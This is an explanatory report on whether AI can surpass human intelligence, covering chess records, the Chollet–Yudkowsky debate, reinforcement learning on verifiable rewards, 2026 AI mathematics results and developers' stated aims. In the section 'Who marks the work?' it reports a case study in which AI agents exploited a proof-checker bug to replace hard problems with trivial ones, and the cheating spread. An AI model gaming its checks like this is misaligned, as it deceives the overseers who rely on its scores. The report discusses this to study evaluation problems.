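Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

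Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of energy or money. Prinz (2013) thinks the argument's most serious problem is that human life may end long before any of this happens. Other defeaters are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to build its successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it worked out that a successor would not serve its interests.

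Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He discussed them with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, whose consensus was that the United States would not block the research because a foreign power might then develop AI+ first. Enthusiasts reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued making better AI would be enough for progress to continue. Chalmers accepts this only if that system is the first AI+, since earlier ones could otherwise restrain it.

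### What digital systems can do that brains can't

Chalmers argues mostly that nothing blocks the way. Genewein and colleagues add a positive case, a list of six properties of digital systems that grow with computing power:

- **Input and output speed.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** Better hardware lets a system carry out each step sooner, or follow many lines of thought at once.
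- **Memory.** Existing models have memorised large parts of the internet, and a machine's working memory can also grow far beyond a person's.
- **Moving between machines.** Operators can transfer a system to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it runs.
- **Exact copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned as well as its program. Operators can back a system up, or start and stop copies as they need them.
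- **Sharing of experience.** One copy's records can help to train the others. Identical copies can even pool the numerical adjustments that they make as they learn.

An operator needs only another computer to run a second copy of a trained model, whereas a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait more than a decade for someone to train from scratch. Physics also leaves a lot of room for signals faster than the brain's. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light travels about 2.5 million times as fast.

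These advantages would take a human-level system past people in speed and quantity without any new idea about intelligence, but they wouldn't necessarily make any single copy a better thinker. Genewein and colleagues allow for this when they call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" for groups of AI systems.

They also mention two disadvantages of digital computers. Digital computers may need more energy than analogue ones, at least in principle. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence also argues that people form deep concepts because they can only utter a few words a second, and so have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything it knows might never learn to compress it. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human concepts, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

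### The record in chess and Go

Chess has the longest record of machines approaching and then passing the best people. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 10 to 1. The figures below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), except the 1984 figure, which comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

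| Year | Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800, a beginner |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631, a little above the average player |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen, the highest human rating | 2882 |
| 2020 | best program | 3558 |

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. Judging by ratings, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. The 1957 rating comes from a diagram without sources, so the later part of the record is better evidence. The top program gained about 58 rating points a year between 1984 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020. Progress slowed slightly but didn't level off at the champion's level. By 2020 the best program was rated 676 points above the human record, a gap at which Magnus Carlsen would be expected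 to score about two points in a hundred games against it. This estimate is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

The programs also ran on increasingly powerful computers. The 1984 machine ran at 4 MHz and the one used by the leading program of 2020 ran at 3,600 MHz, and clock speed is only part of the difference. The steady gain in rating took an enormous increase in computing power.

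Go followed the same course. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs had reached beginner level by 1987, became superhuman in 2017 and continued to improve until at least 2020. The time programs take to cross the human range varies a lot between tasks. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

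The human champion's level was not a barrier in either game, but programs took a long time to reach it. Chess programs could beat the average player in 1984 but could not beat everyone until about 2006, which only just fits Chalmers's "within decades". Some of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, though, and the range would look narrower if everyone had trained equally hard.

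Games may still be a misleading guide to other work, because their rules are exact, it is always clear who won, and a program can play millions of games at little cost. A program for the video game Dota 2 needed 45,000 years of play, according to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a reader's commentary on a paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Nobody can run a company or treat a patient that many times to see what works. Skill at a game also doesn't transfer to other tasks, which is why *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI.

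Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on the best human player, but some tasks leave none. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Some paid work is probably similar. If a clerk already files every document correctly, a machine could only do the job faster or more cheaply. The fact that machines can surpass people at chess therefore doesn't show that they can do so at every task, although mathematics, engineering and scientific research don't look like tasks that people already do perfectly.

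### Are designers stuck at their own level?

Chalmers also mentions the possibility that human beings can create intelligence up to their own level and no higher. He finds it implausible but says little about why anyone might believe it. The best reason is practical. While a system is worse than people, its developers can show it good answers and correct its mistakes. Once it is better than they are, they have no examples to show it and may not recognise an improvement. Progress might then be hardest just above the human level, even if no physical limit exists there.

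Designers can sometimes judge a machine's work even when it is better than their own. The programmer who wrote the chess program Rybka was a good player but no match for Kasparov. He could still improve the program by seeing which version won more games. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm an argument that no person would have found.

The objection has more force where people have to judge the result, as with a business strategy or a philosophical argument. Genewein and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems on the way to ASI, because nobody has a method of scoring general ability that works above the human level and can be scaled up quickly. So systems may well go far beyond people in subjects where answers can be checked and improve more slowly elsewhere.

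### Is intelligence something anyone can turn up?

Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, objects to the idea of a single scale of intelligence with a human level marked on it. In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that all intelligence is specialised for a particular way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He compared trying to raise intelligence by improving only the brain to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up only its conveyor belt.

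Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of what he considers a trivial result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, explained what is wrong with the argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

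His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *M* heads and *N* tails,

probability of heads on the next toss = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because even a thousand heads in a row would provide no information about the next toss, and no method could beat guessing. The theorem describes that situation, but real coins and most other things have patterns.

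In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for a coin with that bias, while Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person is more general still and can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only conclude that a third of the tosses are heads. The ideal predictor inside AIXI is more general than a person and can learn any pattern that a short program can generate. People are one point in this ordering, so Yudkowsky seems right that the theorem doesn't put a limit at the human level.

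Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its outstanding problems. Yudkowsky answered that people all have the same brain design, with small variations. Nobody could have worked out from the cleverest chimpanzee that a closely related species would walk on the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who treats human geniuses as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the next step up would bring a gain as large as the step from chimpanzees to people.

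The case for going past human level also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Chalmers restates his argument using any ability, such as programming, that helps a system build systems with more of the same ability. If programming ability grows this way, other abilities will grow to the extent that they correlate with it or with the ability to build systems that have them. He leaves open how strong those correlations are, but finds it easier to believe that science would benefit than that happiness would. The reader's notes on Chollet's paper compare intelligence to physical fitness. Fitness is real, since LeBron James would learn to juggle faster than most people, but every human would score zero if it were measured by performance at an average spot in the solar system.

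Chollet has since made a different argument, which would put a ceiling specifically near the human level. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes and criticises a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how much general understanding a system gets out of its experience. No system can learn more from an observation than the observation contains, so the ratio has a maximum, and Chollet thinks people are already fairly close to it. Machines may have more speed and memory, but he says people can get most of that from computers and notebooks.

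The bound exists, at least in theory, since AIXI's predictor marks it. It is much less certain that people are near it. As evidence, Towell reports that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles with very few examples each, and that AI systems score far lower. The claim about AI systems is out of date, since ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% on the original puzzles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. But that model had learned from far more data than any person sees, so its score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as people do, and Chollet could be right about the ratio.

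Even if machines could never learn more efficiently than people, that wouldn't be enough to stop them at the human level. Towell points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once. AlphaFold can process the interactions among all the parts of a protein at once, and it predicts protein structures, which decades of human effort with supercomputers and notebooks had not managed to do reliably. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person but could hold a thousand times as much in working memory would surely be better at some kinds of science.

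### A world short of data and time

AlphaFold also supports the other side, because it learned from an archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Without those measurements, a cleverer program might not have helped much. Chollet made a more general argument in 2017 that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and that most of what looks like human intelligence is stored outside the head, in books, tools and institutions. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

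Yudkowsky asks why a machine couldn't use the same books and tools as people do, only faster. He also doubts that human groups combine their intelligence well. Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. But chess suits a single mind. Chollet's argument is stronger for projects like a modern chip factory, which no individual, however gifted, could build alone.

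Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any ASI. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Others come from mathematics. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and some scheduling problems probably have no fast exact solution. These limits also apply to people, and none of them lies at the human level. Practical limits matter sooner. Measurements are never perfectly precise, building things takes time and materials, and an experiment on a living organism takes as long as the organism's biological processes take, unless someone can simulate them accurately.

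A simple calculation shows how much waiting can matter. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes a year of pure thought in about five weeks. But suppose that half of a year-long project is thinking and the other half is waiting for experiments. The thinking shrinks from 26 weeks to 2.6, the waiting still takes 26, and the whole project takes 28.6 weeks. It goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if a share *w* of the project is waiting and thinking becomes *s* times as fast,

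speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 48 times |

With half the time spent waiting, even infinitely fast thought would only double the speed of the project.

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, but had ordinary computers for their experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. By this formula, waiting could take up only about 2% of their work, which seems low for a field in which a large training run can take months. But the share isn't fixed, and he expected such researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. A fast thinker can also plan more carefully and run fewer experiments, or replace some with simulations.

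How far this works depends on the subject. A mathematician rarely has to wait for anything, but a researcher testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years may have to wait the full ten years. Chollet's objection is therefore a good reason to expect some fields to advance much faster than others beyond the human level. It gives little reason to expect progress to stop there, because the machine finishes before the person even in the slowest row of the table.

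## Can a model trained on human writing become better than the people who wrote it?

Even if machines can go well beyond people, language models might not. During pretraining, a model like GPT-4 learns to predict what people wrote. If a writer made an arithmetic slip, the model scores better by predicting the slip than by predicting the right answer. A perfect imitator of human writers would write no better than they do, so GPT-4's successors might level off near the quality of the best human text.

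### Predicting text and writing it

The usual reply is that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a textbook contains the line "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors, which is harder. For numbers of several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. A chemist can read a melting point off an instrument, but a model has to work it out from the compound's name. Pretraining continues to favour better predictions after the model has overtaken the author, so the training goal does not limit the model to human-level skill.

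Pretraining favours superhuman predictive skill, but a model may never learn it. No language model has learned to factor enormous numbers by reading about them. A model that did have superhuman predictive skill might not show it. If a user gives it the first half of a mediocre essay, it will write a mediocre second half, because that is the most likely continuation. Developers need some way to get better answers out of it than its sources would have given.

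### Averaging out mistakes

A model can become better than the people it learned from by cancelling out their individual mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess. They trained small transformers on a dataset of about a billion games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models processed each game as a string of text and learned to predict the next character. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three settings of the chess program Stockfish, and it lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

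The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not become better than they were.

The explanation is statistical. Let *f*_i(*y*|*x*) be the probability that player *i* makes move *y* in position *x*. A model that imitates *k* players perfectly learns their average:

*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*_i(*y*|*x*)

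If the model picks moves at random with these probabilities, it gets the players' average result and can't beat the best of them. But its operators can shift probability towards the most likely moves by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move with the highest average probability, which amounts to holding a vote among the players.

Suppose only one move in a chess position saves the queen. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen mistakes, each at most 10% of the time. A model that chooses each move as often as the players do saves the queen 40% of the time, but one that always plays their most common move saves it every time, which none of the players does.

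In the experiment, lowering the temperature improved the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that the model gained mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed, since they found less variety in the moves of the players it learned from. They also warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. A medical model could use the same effect to avoid individual doctors' mistakes, but it would repeat the mistakes that the whole profession makes.

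### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoided the problem by learning chess, shogi and Go without any human games. It began with the rules and a neural network that played at random, and then repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result.
2. A search uses these guesses to look ahead. It tries the promising moves, then the likely replies, and spends more time on the lines that hold up. This produces a revised set of move probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
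3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where the sum runs over the possible moves *a*. The network gradually learns to see at a glance what previously took a search to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network learns in turn. AlphaZero went on to beat the strongest existing chess programs, which were already far better than any person.

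The loop needs a perfect simulator and a reliable final score. The simulator lets the search look ahead. A chess program has both, but a program that writes legal advice can't calculate how a judge will respond and may never get feedback on whether the advice was good.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming are in between, because a program can often check the final answer even though nobody can search through every possible argument. Developers use reinforcement learning for these subjects, with a checker that gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a mark *r*_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common method then compares each mark with the average *r̄* and standard deviation *σ* of the group:

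*A*_i = (*r*_i − *r̄*) / *σ*

Training makes an attempt more likely if its *A*_i is positive and less likely if its *A*_i is negative. If two attempts out of eight succeed, *A*_i is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If only one succeeds, its *A*_i is about +2.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

This process uses no human solutions, so a model can learn a method that nobody has shown it. But it first has to find the method by chance in one of its attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all the attempts fail, every *A*_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely to happen with the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

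Developers can get more successes by spending more test-time compute. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, 256 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. The developer can then train the next model on the successful attempts, so that it needs fewer tries to succeed. This is the same training loop that AlphaZero used, with repeated attempts in place of search.

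*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a test of the whole procedure on a trillion-parameter model. After pretraining, the model learned through reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, without any worked solutions written by people. It then scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, a hard American competition for school students. The researchers selected its best solutions and trained the original pretrained model on them, which raised the score to 88.1%. Another round of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%.

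### Does this training add ability?

A model's score can rise simply because it has become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, without learning anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

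Models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On a competition exam, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

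A model given hundreds of tries can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level questions. The model had found a valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do the same.

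Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but not the conclusion. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is already practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice can't raise its pass@256. But practice can make the model rely so heavily on a few approaches that it loses others. In their experiment, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% late in training, while the single-attempt score barely changed.

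After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved, which hid the gain in the total. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Their version of the method marks wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which presumably pushes the model away from approaches that don't work. That would explain why the point that a model learns nothing when every attempt fails doesn't seem to hold here.

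Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But their method includes a few worked solutions from a teacher model, so it is partly distillation. The result is good evidence that a weak model can get past its own limits with help, but much poorer evidence about the strongest model, which has no stronger teacher.

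Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no detectable link to reasoning early in the training and a clear one by the end. The paper treats them as reasoning behaviours that the training built from scratch, but they might have existed before in a form too weak to detect.

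*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) seems to offer the most useful way to think about the dispute. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until a model can chain them into solutions that the base model didn't have. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% a step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it will succeed 60% of the time. For a 50-step proof, the same improvement raises its success rate from less than one in a quadrillion to about one in thirteen, so a proof that was practically out of reach becomes feasible.

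So a model can gain a lot of ability from "sharpening" alone. How far it can learn completely new skills is still unclear, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) acknowledges. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier developers' models, and size may matter. *Ring-Zero* reports that the trillion-parameter model benefited more from reinforcement learning than a model about a tenth of its size, especially on harder tests. But the test scores measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they don't show whether the training enlarged the range of problems the model could solve.

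### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a more direct test, because a model can't produce a new proof by copying an old one. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a corrected version in September 2026. However, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

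Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open. AI solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget. Settling an open question is evidently different from solving a very hard exercise, although a larger budget might have produced more solutions.

Whether a problem is still open also needs checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list had missed.

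The claims of autumn 2026 have held up better. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

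Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct. However, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that human mathematicians were nearing a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what the system can do without human help.

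On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It did not publish the prompts, and the mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the results.

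The checking is far from finished. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

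Even if many of the unchecked results fail, the formalised proofs alone seem to include results that no person had reached, so it would be hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have written. But mathematics is where the checking loop works best, so success there is weak evidence about fields such as management or medicine. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve in its roughly 4,000 attempts. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem it still can't solve.

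### The supply of human data

Developers have so far started by training models on a large supply of human text, and they are using it up. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

The obvious substitute for human writing is text that models write themselves. If developers train each model on the unfiltered output of the last, the results tend to stop improving and can get worse, because errors accumulate and no new information is added. But if the output is filtered, for example by a proof checker that rejects bad attempts, the remaining text contains new information about which attempts were right. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that developers may be able to use computing power to produce training data, much as AlphaZero did, and that the shortage of human writing could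 slow progress without stopping it.

Some researchers suggest simulations as another source of training data. Google DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world, so more computing power meant more experience to learn from. This works only where developers can build a good simulator. Chan and colleagues think the approach suits AI research, because AI agents can quickly test whether a change to a program helps. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratories, which are slower and more expensive.

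The data wall therefore looks like a serious obstacle to making models better at everything by training them on more text. It is a smaller obstacle in subjects where a computer can generate problems and check the answers.

### The abstraction barrier

Even unlimited data might not help if all of it uses concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that experiences the world and connects its symbols to those experiences.

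They illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. The model would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to draw on. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. Today's models didn't have to invent the concept of force, because people had already extracted it from observation over many generations and written it down. On this view, fast progress up to the human level is weak evidence about progress beyond it.

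The thought experiment's conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is unfair. No person before Newton could have reached general relativity either. That took more than two centuries of further mathematics, instruments and experiments, and the imaginary model has only its library. A fairer test would be to give a model the same observations a person had and see whether it could take the same next step. Researchers could try this by removing a discovery and everything that depends on it from the training data, although they would find it hard to be sure they had removed every trace.

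The new mathematical results don't settle the matter. A model can prove a famous conjecture by combining known techniques in a new way, and mathematicians posed most famous conjectures in terms they already understood. It would be better evidence if a model came up with a new definition or theory and mathematicians adopted it because it made other problems easier.

If the barrier exists, developers may still be able to get around it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems could become superintelligent together even if no single system formed concepts that people couldn't. Alternatively, systems could learn new concepts from sensors and experiments, as people did. They would then have to test their ideas against the physical world, so their progress would depend partly on how quickly experiments could be done.

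### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models won't reach even human-level intelligence. Text leaves out most of what people know about the world, he says, such as how objects move when someone pushes them. A four-year-old has never read a book but has taken in a huge amount of information by sight. LeCun wants to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and then use those predictions to plan.

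He has also argued that errors must pile up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

The formula is right, but its assumptions look wrong for current models. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can run its program and fix whatever fails, so most errors are recoverable. Models also now complete longer tasks than we would expect if errors accumulated as the formula implies. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Mathematics and programming involve very little handling of physical objects, so success in them doesn't answer his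 point.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that scaling will be enough. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that superintelligence, if possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", though he gives little argument for it. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence much more seriously, but they agree that the standard recipe is incomplete. They report a fairly broad consensus that it won't reach even human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They disagree with Newport mainly about how hard it will be to find the missing parts.

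### Who marks the work?

Every method for improving a model beyond human examples requires a way to distinguish better answers from worse ones, even when those answers are better than any person's.

Mathematics already shows some of the difficulty. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 dense pages long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Lean can still verify that such a proof is valid, provided someone has checked that the formal statement means what it should, but there is no comparable way to check an economic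 policy that no economist can follow.

Developers can use AI systems as judges, but a model under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the study think that giving them such power could have contained it.

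More capable models will presumably be better at finding such bugs, so the checkers have to improve too. Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways to extend evaluation beyond the human level. One is to automate test writing, for example by having AI systems compete against each other, as AlphaZero competed against itself. That can supply endless marks, but nobody knows how to choose a practical set of contests that measures general ability. The other is to judge systems by their progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. These cover much more of what people care about, but feedback is slow and rare.

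## Why would developers not stop at a human-level system?

Several of the leading developers say they intend to go beyond human-level systems. Developers might still decide that a human-level system is good enough, even if they find a way to judge work that is better than their own. A machine that could do most office jobs would be worth a fortune, and its makers would presumably find it easier to understand and control than a much cleverer one.

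### What the developers say they are building

Company statements tend to mix aims with forecasts and marketing, and only the aims bear directly on whether a developer would stop.

OpenAI has stated its aim most openly. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". Two weeks later, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, describes how Altman tried to calm them. He was correcting a claim about what OpenAI already had, and he didn't withdraw the aim. In June he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

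Other statements by Altman are forecasts or sales talk. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. That forecast could be wrong even if the aim is sincere. A year later he said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He was speaking at a sales event with the head of Amazon Web Services, which offers OpenAI's models to its customers, so this claim is best read as marketing.

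OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), is more guarded. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. The limits would still let AI surpass people, restricting only how far, and Altman expects society to relax them as safety measures improve.

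Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he committed himself to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the aim was to give everyone a superintelligence that helps them achieve their personal goals. He forecast that superintelligence was "now in sight", but his only evidence was that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly. He also predicted that devices such as glasses, which Meta sells, would become people's main computers. An assistant that knows its owner well and helps them be a better friend may not need to outperform experts at anything, so it is unclear how much of the aim is superintelligence in the usual sense.

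Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It does not plan to make a human-level product at which it could stop. It plans to improve its systems as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and claims that its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure.

Microsoft's aim is narrower. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes systems that mostly work in one domain and have limited autonomy. His example is medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases and doctors solved at best about 20%. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the company will accept less than maximum capability to keep people in control. A machine that far surpassed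 doctors only at diagnosis would be narrow, like AlphaFold, so Microsoft could achieve a good part of its aim without building ASI.

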